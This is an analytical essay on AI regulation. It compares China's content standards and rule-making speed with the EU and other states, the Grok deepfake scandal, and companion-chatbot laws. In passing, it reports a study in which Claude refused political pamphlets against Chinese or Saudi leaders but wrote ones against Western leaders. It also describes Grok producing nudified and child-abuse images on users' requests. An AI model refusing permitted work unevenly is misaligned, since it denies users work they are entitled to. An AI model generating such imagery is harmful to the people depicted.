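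TC260's omissions also support the critics. The committee based the standard on a technical document of February 2024, which included a request that developers pay attention to long-term dangers such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological and chemical weapons. The draft standard dropped this passage, as Bit Wise pointed out. None of the 31 categories in the final text names weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control, although a tester could classify a request for a bomb recipe as terrorism or violence.

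Much of the standard, however, concerns matters other than ideology. Providers must get consent before training on personal information, and an app that uses options menus should let users withhold their conversations from training within four clicks. If a service is suitable for minors, guardians must be able to limit minors' time on it. Providers must also have a complaints channel and a time limit for handling complaints. A regulator interested only in censorship would not need these rules. It is harder to tell whether companies obey them, because assessors check many of them by reading the company's own documents.

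### What happens when foreign models take the test

If the test measured mainly loyalty to the Communist Party, American models should do badly on it. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) checked this at Tongji University in Shanghai, in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*. One co-author, Zhu Yue, has recommended the Chinese framework to the world as a blueprint. The team put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models, nine Chinese and eleven from other countries.

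Of the 2,303 questions, 2,100 came from a public collection by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard. The team wrote the other 203, which cover the Chinese constitution. Of these, 90 ask for facts, 90 test whether the model understands legal provisions, and 23 describe a situation to analyse. Three AI models judged each answer by majority vote, after legal experts had corrected samples of their verdicts.

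Chinese models complied more on average than foreign models in all six categories of question. The gap was widest on constitutional questions and violations of "core socialist values", and narrower on commercial matters. As the critics would expect, the models differed most where China's rules are least like those of other countries.

However, five of the eleven foreign models also passed, including models from the Claude and GPT series. Cui and colleagues published exact scores for ten of the twenty models.

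| Chinese models | Compliance | Other models | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 98.0% | Claude-4.5 | 98.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 96.8% | GPT-5.1 | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6% | Gemma2-27B | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 86.4% | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.2% |
| Yi-34B | 73.2% | Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% |

An American model scored highest of these ten, and two of the five Chinese models fall short of the standard's 90 per cent. Age partly explains this, because Yi-34B came out before 2024, when Chinese developers still had no detailed standard to train for.

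Cui and colleagues conclude that American and Chinese models differ less than people commonly assume. There are at least two possible explanations. One is that most of the questions concern things nearly every developer guards against, such as discrimination, fraud and incitement to violence, so a generally careful model passes without any training in Chinese politics. Another is that a refusal usually counts as compliant, and American models may refuse some political requests too. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but refused to write one against the leaders of China or Saudi Arabia. If such caution is common, a foreign model can pass partly because it already avoids offending authoritarian governments.

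A second experiment makes loyalty an even less likely explanation. Cui and colleagues gave the models the text of the Chinese constitution and asked them to ground their answers in it. GPT-5.1 scored 100 per cent, Claude-4.5 scored 93 and DeepSeek-7B scored 30. Models that scored higher also tended to comply more overall, with a correlation of 0.69 across the ten models. The team suggests that the constitution may be a fundamental source of the norms behind compliance. With only ten models, it is at least as plausible that newer and more capable ones are better at both tasks.

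The benchmark measures compliance with Chinese content rules, not safety in general. An accurate account of the Tiananmen killings could lower a model's score. Short questions and answers also hardly test whether a model helps attackers or makes its users dependent. The scores therefore can't show whether Chinese models are safer or less safe than American ones.

### Strict on information, lenient on industry

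The critics' account does not easily explain some of the newer rules, such as a ban on virtual partners for minors, which does nothing obvious to keep the Party in power. But the defenders' account does not explain why a state that can act so quickly has done so little about AI and jobs. According to a third view, each account is partly right. Authoritarian states can regulate well when a harm threatens social stability and the remedy does not reduce economic growth, but they regulate late or weakly when either condition is missing.

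Angela Zhang provides most of the reasoning behind this view, though she does not state it as a general law. She describes an approach that combines strict control of information with friendly treatment of industry. This approach arises because the Party bases its claim to rule on several things, including growth, stability and national pride. AI can threaten stability by helping people to organise, but it can also strengthen surveillance and the economy. Rules on political content protect the Party from that threat, while lenient rules on nearly everything else help it gain those benefits.

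The state also has a direct stake in the industry it regulates. It sets AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. Yu (2026) shows in *China's Approach to AI* that the government plans power stations and data centres together, steers state-linked buyers towards Chinese chips, and has directed university funding towards fields that AI companies recruit from. A regulator in such a state has to work against other parts of its own government if it wants to restrict a profitable AI product.

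Angela Zhang adds that the leadership faced two other pressures as the generative AI rules took shape. American controls on chip exports made AI a matter of national rivalry, and a weak economy made the leadership reluctant to frighten investors. Job losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy were real harms, but they had not become serious threats to stability, so the state had little incentive to regulate them strictly.

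### The crackdown's reversal and the 2023 draft

The leadership learned from the technology crackdown that strict regulation could damage the economy. The campaign wiped more than a trillion dollars off the market value of Chinese technology companies and deterred people from investing or starting businesses in consumer technology. The crackdown, the handling of Covid-19 and intervention in the property market had all contributed to an economic slump by 2023, and the government turned to restoring confidence. That September, for instance, the CAC responded to complaints from businesses and investors by proposing to drop security assessments for most transfers of data abroad.

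The generative AI measures came in the middle of this turn. Angela Zhang compared the CAC's draft of April 2023 with the final text of July, provision by provision. The draft required output and training data to be "true and accurate", while the final text requires providers to take suitable steps to that end. This replaced strict liability with something closer to negligence, where a provider is at fault only if it has not taken enough care. The draft had also given providers three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content, which can be very expensive for a large model. The final text has no such deadline.

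The scope of the rules also shrank. The exemption for services that are not open to the public also covers companies that build AI tools for other businesses. The draft required providers to suspend or cut off users who broke the rules or violated commercial and social ethics. Now providers must act only when users do something illegal, and they may warn those users or limit what they can do instead of cutting them off.

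Some of the deleted provisions would have protected users. The draft banned providers from profiling users, but the final text only prohibits keeping identifying information, or passing on what users type, in ways that are already illegal. The final text kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values" and the security assessment for services that can sway opinion. Where control and growth conflicted, the drafters gave up accuracy and some privacy rather than content security.

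New clauses promoted the industry, and the drafters added a law on scientific progress to the measures' legal basis. Angela Zhang interprets the result as a victory for officials who wanted to develop AI over those who wanted tight control. She quotes the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who wrote that month that "the failure to develop AI" was the biggest threat to national security. Zhang Linghan later defended the "small, fast and targeted" method and is among the named drafters of the content standard.

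Something similar had happened to the E-Commerce Law, whose first draft contained eight detailed provisions on protecting data. Most of them were removed after technology companies lobbied intensively. The final rules on AI companions were also softer than the draft on several points. Companies can thus contest Chinese rules to some extent, though mostly in private and before the rules are final. Users have no comparable access, and the evidence supports this narrower complaint better than the critics' claim that nobody can contest anything.

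Concern for growth affects even content security. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that in three months the authorities took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content they considered illegal or harmful. It adds that, according to the Wall Street Journal, some officials hesitate to regulate too much for fear of holding China back.

### Problems with the third view

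The crackdown only partly supports the third view. It hurt growth badly, yet the leadership continued it for about two years, which would not have happened if growth always came first. A more careful version of the view is that leaders weigh stability against growth and can change their minds abruptly. If so, conflict between the two aims should lead to swings between leniency and severity as well as weak rules.

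The view that speed depends on the harm can also become impossible to refute. Its supporters can explain any strict rule afterwards by saying that the harm threatened stability, and the absence of one by saying that the remedy conflicted too much with the state's other aims. To avoid this, researchers have to classify each harm before looking at how the state responded. They can use the government's published plans to do so. For example, any rule that slows adoption would conflict with its "AI+" targets.

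The classification can also change. In early 2024, Angela Zhang wrote that AI's social harms posed no immediate threat to stability. Since then, public worry about jobs has reached the leadership. If that worry keeps growing, under the third view we should expect firmer rules on layoffs, even if they hurt companies somewhat. Continued reliance on the voluntary guidelines of October 2026 would in that case be evidence against this view.

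Elected governments also prefer to act on harms that voters can see, with remedies that require little sacrifice. The difference between them and authoritarian governments should appear when a remedy conflicts with the government's aims. In a democracy, an opposition party, a court or a newspaper can force the issue onto the agenda, while in China this depends on the leadership changing its mind. If democracies were equally slow in those cases, that would suggest the pattern has little to do with authoritarian rule.

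The table shows what the third view predicts for an authoritarian state. A harm is visible if the public notices it and can trace it to AI, and hidden if only specialists can detect it or it has not happened yet. Visibility is used as a proxy for the threat to stability, because people rarely get angry about something they cannot see. Classifying the examples takes some judgement.

| | Remedy in line with the state's aims | Remedy against the state's aims |
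|---|---|---|
| Harm visible | A binding rule soon after the outcry, then detailed standards and active enforcement. Example: virtual partners for minors. | Reassurance and voluntary guidance first. Severe measures if unrest seems likely, followed by a retreat when growth suffers. Example: job losses from AI. |
| Harm hidden | A late start, since no complaints push the matter forward, then a cheap technical requirement once specialists persuade officials. Example: checks for hidden backdoors in models. | Hardly any binding rules until an accident makes the harm visible. Example: limits on developing very capable models. |

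## How fast governments have acted on AI, and how to measure it

China makes AI rules faster than democracies do by some measures, but by others a democracy was quicker. China has still not enacted the general AI law it announced in 2023. Defenders and critics of Chinese AI regulation disagree about most things, but both assume that China is faster.

### Four clocks

People who call a government fast rarely say what they timed. After a harm becomes public, a government usually publishes a draft rule, adopts a binding one, lets it take effect, and at some point enforces it for the first time. Regulatory lag can mean the time from the harm becoming public to any of these four steps.

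A draft is the easiest step to complete quickly because it normally binds nobody, although drafts published in November 2020 shook China's technology industry within days. Governments can adopt a rule years before its duties apply. The date of effect is when companies have to comply, whether or not they do. The first enforcement action is closest to the point where harm might decrease, but it is hard to date because regulators often begin with private letters.

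ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is a convenient starting point for measuring speed because every government could see it at about the same time. The table counts days from that release for China's generative AI measures and for the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

| Step | China: generative AI measures | EU: AI Act rules on general-purpose models |
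|---|---|---|
| Draft | 11 April 2023 (132 days) | 21 April 2021 for the Act as a whole (588 days before ChatGPT); lawmakers added these models later |
| Binding rule published | 13 July 2023 (225 days) | 12 July 2024 (590 days) |
| Duties take effect | 15 August 2023 (258 days) | 2 August 2025 (976 days) |
| First use | 31 August 2023, first chatbots cleared for public launch (274 days) | 24 August 2026, first formal requests for information (1,363 days) |

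China is far ahead in the last three rows, but the bottom row compares different kinds of action. China first used its rule to give providers the clearance they needed to launch, while the EU first sent questions to companies, many of which had been selling their models for years.

A democracy enforced a law against ChatGPT before China had draft rules for generative AI. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release and twelve days before China's draft, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI switched the service off in Italy and brought it back at the end of April with new privacy notices and an age check. The Italian authority did not need an AI rule because it could use the data protection law that the EU had adopted in 2016.

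The choice of starting date matters just as much. China's first AI rule, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. That was more than four years after the Party became alarmed about ByteDance's news apps in 2017, but only about six months after the August 2021 draft. Someone who picks the starting date after seeing the results can make almost any government look quick, so a fair comparison needs a starting event that applies to every country and is chosen in advance.

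### General AI laws in Europe and China

It is also a little unfair to compare a narrow Chinese measure with a European law that covers areas as different as medical devices and job applications. If we compare only general laws, the EU is far ahead of China.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force 1,198 days later, on 1 August 2024. The member states' governments took 594 days, almost half of that time, to agree on a common position. Reaching a deal with the European Parliament took another 368 days, and the final votes and publication took the remaining 236. China has not passed a general AI law forty-two months after announcing that it was preparing one.

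Most of the Act's duties were set to apply only after its entry into force. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The largest group, for "high-risk" systems, was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems used in fields such as recruitment, education or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. The stated aim is to give companies more time, since many of the technical standards and guidelines they need are unfinished.

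Under the new dates, the stand-alone duties will start six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them. A critic of the EU can fairly say that the most important part of the Act is still late, if speed is measured by when rules take effect. A defender can reply that the duties would have been hard to follow without standards, and that a vague duty in force isn't obviously better than a clear one that comes later.

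Rules on labelling AI-generated content allow a closer comparison, because both China and the EU have them. China's took effect in September 2025. The EU's duty to watermark synthetic content began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while systems already on the market had until 2 December. China was therefore eleven months ahead for new systems and fifteen months ahead for existing ones.

The EU passed the postponement quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package, and lawmakers separated it from the rest so that it would take effect before the original deadline. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, 250 days after the proposal and six days before that deadline. China took slightly longer to get from ChatGPT's release to a rule in effect. A system with many veto players can evidently act fast when they all dislike what will happen if they do nothing.

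The EU has only just begun enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such a request is far from a fine, but it is the first step that a company can't ignore. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the authorities, found the office very cooperative before the requests. The office now expects companies to have their documentation ready, and providers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk. In October the rules faced their first enforcement test, over incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

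### Other authoritarian states

If authoritarian rule made governments act fast on AI, it should do so outside China too. The table covers only general AI laws and groups states using V-Dem's four classes. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for their government or legislature. Electoral autocracies hold them, but the elections are not free and fair. The table combines the other two classes, electoral and liberal democracies.

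| Jurisdiction | V-Dem class | Passed | In effect | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mostly democracies | May 2024 | From August 2024, in phases until August 2028 | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Japan | Democracy | 28 May 2025 | 1 September 2025 | No penalties |
| Kazakhstan | Electoral autocracy | Signed 17 November 2025 | 18 January 2026 | Labels on AI content, bans on some manipulative systems |
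| South Korea | Democracy | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Small fines, which the government has suspended for at least a year |
| Vietnam | Closed autocracy | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | Existing systems get 12 to 18 months to comply |
| China | Closed autocracy | Not passed | – | Narrow measures instead |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | None by the end of 2025 | – | A 2020 law on AI experiments |
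| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | None by the end of 2025 | – | Strategies and guidelines |

In this sample, regime type does not predict much about how fast governments acted. The EU's general AI law took effect first and Japan's second, and the Kazakh and South Korean laws took effect within four days of each other. Three of the five autocracies had no general law by the end of 2025, but neither did Britain or the United States. Eight cases are too few to rule out an effect, and a different eight might show one.

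The autocracies look a little faster at applying a law once it has passed. Kazakhstan took 62 days and Vietnam 81, compared with 96 in Japan and 392 in South Korea. Some of this difference is deliberate, because South Korea gave companies a year to prepare before its law applied. Vietnam allows time to prepare after its law takes effect, so a hospital that already used an AI system in March 2026 has until September 2027 to comply.

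Japan's case fits Tsebelis's theory of veto players better than any theory about democracy. In 2025 the Japanese government got its AI bill through both houses in three months, even though it lacked a majority in the lower house. The law relies on voluntary cooperation, so it changed the status quo very little and gave the opposition little to oppose. It would have been much more surprising if a law with heavy fines had passed that quickly.

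A government can pass an AI law early without protecting people. In 2020, Russia created a five-year legal experiment in Moscow that loosened data rules so that companies could develop AI there. Measured by the date of its first binding AI law, Russia was the fastest government in the table, ahead of China and the EU, but that law was meant to help the industry.

The United Arab Emirates has tried to shorten the drafting stage. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to connect the country's laws with court rulings and data on public services, and to use AI to suggest amendments. Officials forecast that this would speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. Such a gain is most plausible in a state where drafting takes up most of the time because few people have to agree. In the EU, about four-fifths of the 1,198 days passed before the 27 governments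 had agreed among themselves and then with the European Parliament, and faster drafting does not resolve disagreements between governments.

### The Grok scandal as a common test

General AI laws differ so much that we can learn only a limited amount about speed by comparing their dates. A better test is how quickly governments respond to a single event that harms people in many countries at once. One such event occurred in the first days of 2026.

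Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. From May 2025 some users asked it to undress women in photographs, and by late December this had become a trend. A user could reply to a woman's picture with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered image publicly. Some requests added bruises or blood. A 24-hour count on 5 and 6 January found 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images per hour. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

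On 9 January X limited image replies from Grok's account to paying subscribers, though everyone could still use the editing button on X and the separate Grok app. On 14 January xAI announced that users on X could no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothes, but reporters found that some still could.

By then governments on four continents had acted. The table lists the main official responses. It labels Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines as borderline because their V-Dem scores are close to the cutoff between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy.

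| Jurisdiction | V-Dem class | First steps (2026) | What they achieved | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Electoral autocracy | 2 January: ministry gives X 72 hours to report on its safeguards | X removed posts and accounts, according to officials | No block |
| France | Democracy | 2 January: ministers report Grok to prosecutors; 3 February: search of X's Paris offices | Evidence for a criminal case; Musk ignored a summons for 20 April | Investigation continuing in April |
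| Britain | Democracy | 5 January: Ofcom contacts X; 12 January: investigation | X closed a gap in its age checks | Open, narrowed on 14 October |
| Japan | Democracy | 9 January: government summons X's subsidiary | No answer from X a week later | Non-binding guidance was the next step available |
| Indonesia | Borderline | 10 January: block | Grok unavailable for 22 days | Lifted on 1 February |
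| Malaysia | Borderline | 11 January: block | X said it had added safeguards | Lifted on 23 January |
| California | Democracy (US) | 14 January: attorney general investigates | Thirty-five state attorneys general called on xAI to stop, 23 January | Private and city lawsuits followed in March |
| Philippines | Borderline | 16 January: block | xAI promised to remove certain tools | Lifted on 21 January |
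| EU | Mostly democracies | 26 January: Commission investigates X | No decision | Undecided on 3 December; new ban since 2 December |
| Canada | Democracy | 11 June: privacy commissioner publishes findings | A finding that Grok had broken privacy law | Finding stands |

The three blocks were the fastest measures that changed what people could do. In each of these countries, a ministry or regulator could order the block itself. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, would have to persuade a court to order one. *Grok ban remains on table* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in late January that Ofcom had not ruled this out but saw a "high bar". Japan, also a democracy, has even weaker tools because its AI law has no penalties. So the difference in speed follows agencies' legal powers more closely than regime type, and a democracy could give its regulator the power to block a service for two weeks.

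Blocking X was also politically harder for some governments than for others. When Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that all options were on the table, a member of the US Congress called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X, and Musk called the British government "fascist". Vergnolle writes that the EU is also under intense American pressure to enforce its platform rules less. Indonesia had no such dispute, or at least no public one. This fits the view that governments, democracies included, act fast when a remedy does not conflict with their other aims.

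The Grok scandal cannot be used to measure how fast China acts on AI, because China, like Russia, had blocked X years earlier. People in both countries could use Grok on X only by getting around the block. Both governments blocked X to control information, before Grok existed, so the blocks are not evidence that they acted to protect people from AI. Turkey had a similar motive when it restricted some of Grok's posts in 2025, after the chatbot insulted the president.

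### What the slow cases did with their time

Ofcom started only three days after the Indian and French governments. It contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened its investigation three days later. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must then gather evidence and, if it finds a breach, issue a provisional decision. The company can respond in full before the final decision. In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

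Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the latest account of the case, updated on 14 October, reports that Ofcom found some pornography on X was still open to accounts that had not proved their users' age. X fixed this at once, without a ruling or a fine, but the fault had little to do with Grok. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about children's access to harmful content, without making a finding, and continued the part about illegal content. If X has broken the law, it could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Eleven months after the alarm over the images that started the case, Ofcom has not issued even a provisional decision on them.

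Giving companies the right to respond takes time, but critics of China worry about the absence of that right there. A company that can answer the evidence may show that the regulator is wrong, but it can also benefit from the delay. In June, people were still using Grok to make and host sexual deepfakes.

In 2025 the British Parliament made it an offence to create intimate images of someone without consent, but the government had still not brought the offence into force by 12 January, when it said it would do so that week. Time to effect was therefore months longer than time to adoption, and the government closed the gap only once the scandal had made it embarrassing. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against the spread of such images.

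The EU also had a relevant law in force, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok, although Grok was part of X or closely tied to it. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle therefore doubts that Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce the Act.

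The EU still made another rule quickly. The amending regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The EU published it on 24 July, 203 days after the French ministers went to the prosecutors, while China took 225 days from ChatGPT's release to publish its rule. China was faster if we count to the date the rules took effect, because its measures took 258 days and the European ban, which applied only from 2 December, took 334. The comparison is somewhat favourable to the EU, because lawmakers could add a short ban to a bill that was already moving, whereas the CAC had to write rules for a whole type of service. If we start counting in May 2025, when the first Grok cases appeared, the EU took nineteen months to bring its ban into effect.

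The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced that violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The guidelines on how the ban applies are still a draft, open for comment until January 2027.

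On that first day, Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, checked the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites and found that nine still opened in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most only asked users to tick a box saying that the person in the photo had agreed. In a test of ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person, none refused the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. One day is too early to judge a ban, and the sites could in theory have recognised that the face was synthetic. Still, very little else had changed when the effect clock stopped.

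### When speed is worth having

The dates don't tell us whether a government should hurry. Delay lets the harm continue, but haste makes mistakes more likely, and a mistaken rule has costs of its own. A simple formula puts the two together:

expected cost = h·t + p·c·T

Here h is the harm per month without a rule, and t is the number of months before a rule reduces it. p is the chance that the rule is wrong, c is the harm a wrong rule does per month, and T is the number of months it takes to correct it. The first part of the formula is the harm from waiting, and the second is the harm from error.

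Suppose, using invented numbers, that having no rule causes 10 units of harm a month and a wrong rule causes 15. A fast government acts after 6 months and has a 40 per cent chance of getting the rule wrong, while a slow one acts after 24 months and has a 20 per cent chance.

| Months to correct a wrong rule (T) | Fast rule | Slow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 + 72 = 132 | 240 + 36 = 276 |
| 60 | 60 + 360 = 420 | 240 + 180 = 420 |
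| 120 | 60 + 720 = 780 | 240 + 360 = 600 |

If both governments can repair a bad rule within a year, the fast one does much better, even though it makes twice as many mistakes. If repairs take five years, the two do equally well, and if they take longer, the slow one does better. The break-even point is the extra harm from waiting (10 × 18 = 180) divided by the extra monthly harm from mistakes (15 × 0.2 = 3), which gives 60 months. If waiting causes 2 units of harm a month instead of 10, the break-even point falls to one year.

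In the formula, t must be the time until harm actually falls, not the time until a draft rule appears. If the fast government publishes its rule after 6 months but companies ignore it for another year, t is 18. The formula's total with quick repairs then rises from 132 to 252, and the fast government's advantage over the slow government's 276 shrinks from 144 to 24.

The formula simplifies by assuming that the harm is steady and that a correct rule ends it completely. It also adds together harms to different people, so a quick rule that protects a million users and silences a few hundred satirists can score well despite the harm to the satirists. For a rare catastrophe, h would have to be an expected value, a small monthly chance multiplied by an enormous loss, and nobody knows either number well.

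Governments had strong reason to act fast on Grok, because at 6,700 images an hour, each day of delay meant about 160,000 more. The blocks were also easy to reverse, and the longest lasted 22 days, so even a mistaken one would have done little harm. But each block covered only one country, and the governments lifted them in return for promises or new safeguards that did not end the abuse. A temporary block gives a government time to seek changes from the company, and its value depends on what the government obtains before lifting it.

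China may not correct ordinary AI rules faster than the EU does. China's generative AI measures took effect 263 days after it finished its synthetic media rules, which proved insufficient for chatbots. The EU took 250 days to propose and complete the postponement of its high-risk duties. Both are imperfect examples of correcting a mistake, because the synthetic media rules stayed in force and some people think the EU's postponement was itself the mistake.

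T also depends on who the mistake hurts. Chinese companies got the accuracy requirement in the draft generative AI rules softened within about three months. The same revision removed a ban on profiling, and users had no comparable way to get it back. T will be short for errors that hurt groups the government hears from quickly, and very long for errors that hurt groups it hardly hears from.

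## Whether fast rules reduce harm

Chinese regulators publish detailed figures on their regulation of AI but very little on whether it works. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Apps that only call a model someone else has filed go through a lighter local registration, and the number registered rose from 435 to 955 over the same ten months.

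The filing total rises whenever companies launch more services, whether or not filing makes any of them safer. It also comes without a count of the services required to file, so readers can't tell how many failed to.

Removal figures are harder still to interpret. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content in the first phase of its 2026 campaign against abuses of AI applications. Tse's figure for 2025 was 3,500 products. The fourfold rise could mean that enforcement has improved, that violations have multiplied, or that the agency now counts differently. It is also unclear what counts as a product. Tian Feng, a commentator quoted in *Southern Metropolis Daily*'s *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), says Shanghai alone took down 14,000 "agents", meaning chatbot characters with their own names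 and personalities. If the national figure includes such characters, Shanghai could account for most of it.

Fines have the same defect, since a year with few fines may reflect good compliance or lazy inspectors. Inspectors could get a better measure by testing random samples of AI products before and after a campaign. If 80 of 1,000 products broke the rules before and 40 of another 1,000 did afterwards, the violation rate would have roughly halved, however many products the agency removed in between. This would measure only compliance, so someone would have to check separately whether users were better off.

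### Companion rules in China, California and New York

AI companions are the best current case for such a check, because three governments have regulated them within a year of each other. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. China's final rules took effect last, on 15 July 2026, 200 days after the CAC published its draft on 27 December 2025.

The American laws probably influenced the Chinese one. Chinese specialists follow American regulation closely and often adapt parts of it, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). Singer and Sheehan also report that Chinese policy discussions often cite the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI.

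The table compares the main duties. The Chinese column follows the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is an AI | All users, with extra reminders for those who seem dependent | When a reasonable person could think otherwise | At the start and at least every three hours |
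| Break reminders | After two hours, for everyone | Every three hours, for known minors | None |
| Self-harm | Assist the user and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Have a protocol against suicide content and refer users to crisis services | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives; a "minor mode"; parental consent under 14 | Safeguards against sexually explicit material | No separate duties |
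| Dependence in adults | Providers may not induce it | No rule | No rule |
| Who enforces | The CAC and other agencies, with app stores checking paperwork | Users who sue for damages | The state attorney general |
| Money at stake | Fines up to 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) | At least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day |

The Chinese rules are the broadest. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* stresses that they treat emotional dependence as a harm in itself, at any age and whatever the chatbot says, while American law concentrates on suicide, sexual content and children. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, attributes the difference to the assumptions behind the laws. In Xin's account, American law lets users decide how intimate to be with a machine and intervenes only in extreme cases, while the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their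 real relationships.

China's duty to contact someone in self-harm cases goes further than a referral to a crisis line. It could save lives, but it could also lead frightened teenagers to stop confiding in the chatbot, so the stricter duty does not necessarily work better.

China's maximum fine is about what New York could charge for two days, and it applies only when someone's life or health has suffered. Other Chinese laws may allow larger penalties, but big companies fear an order to stop the service or removal from the app stores more. China also requires a safety assessment before launch, which providers must repeat when a service passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. The American states mostly wait for something to go wrong. Just Security points out that the Chinese assessment, though detailed, has no separate category for emotional dependence, even though the rules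 are distinctive for addressing that harm.

### What companies got changed

The CAC took comments on its draft until 25 January 2026, according to the notice republished by Huanqiu. Industry complained mainly about training data. The existing standard lets companies train models on users' conversations unless users opt out, while the draft would have required each user's separate consent. In a commentary translated in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, predicted that AI companies would object together. Chen used the data settings of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, as an example and asked how many people would agree if the request appeared as soon as they opened the app.

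The final rules require separate consent only for conversations that count as sensitive personal information. That probably includes a chat about depression but not one about football, so companies kept much of their data. Singer and Sheehan had named this clause in February as a prime candidate for softening, though the timing doesn't prove that companies' objections caused the change.

The drafters also dropped a ban on imitating the relatives of elderly users. They removed the requirement for a human to take over the conversation in a suicidal crisis, which may have been an improvement. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly joining what felt like a private conversation could make the crisis worse.

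Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, expected the CAC to weaken another clause, which required training data to reflect "core socialist values", but the CAC kept it. As in the 2023 generative AI measures, the CAC weakened privacy requirements but kept those on political content.

The final rules on minors are stricter than the draft in one respect and looser in another. The draft would have let minors use companion services with a guardian's consent. The final text bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18, even with consent, but requires consent for other companions only under 14. A fifteen-year-old can therefore talk to a virtual friend without a guardian's consent. The final text also added fines, whereas the draft relied mainly on warnings and orders to correct faults.

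### After 15 July

The largest platforms responded quickly. Tencent removed custom characters from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba closed the same feature in Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, as Sixth Tone reported in *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Just Security puts Doubao at about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen at 166 million, though only some of those users used characters.

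The rules allow companions for adults and did not require platforms to shut the feature. Zhang Linghan told *Southern Metropolis Daily* that the platforms did so to be safe, because they hosted far too many user-made characters to check each one. Zhang, who generally defends China's narrow and fast rules, considers the lack of clear thresholds the biggest difficulty. Nobody has set a number for when a chatbot "induces addiction" or when a user's distress calls for intervention. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also find the definitions weak and want the rules to identify vulnerable users by mental state as well as age.

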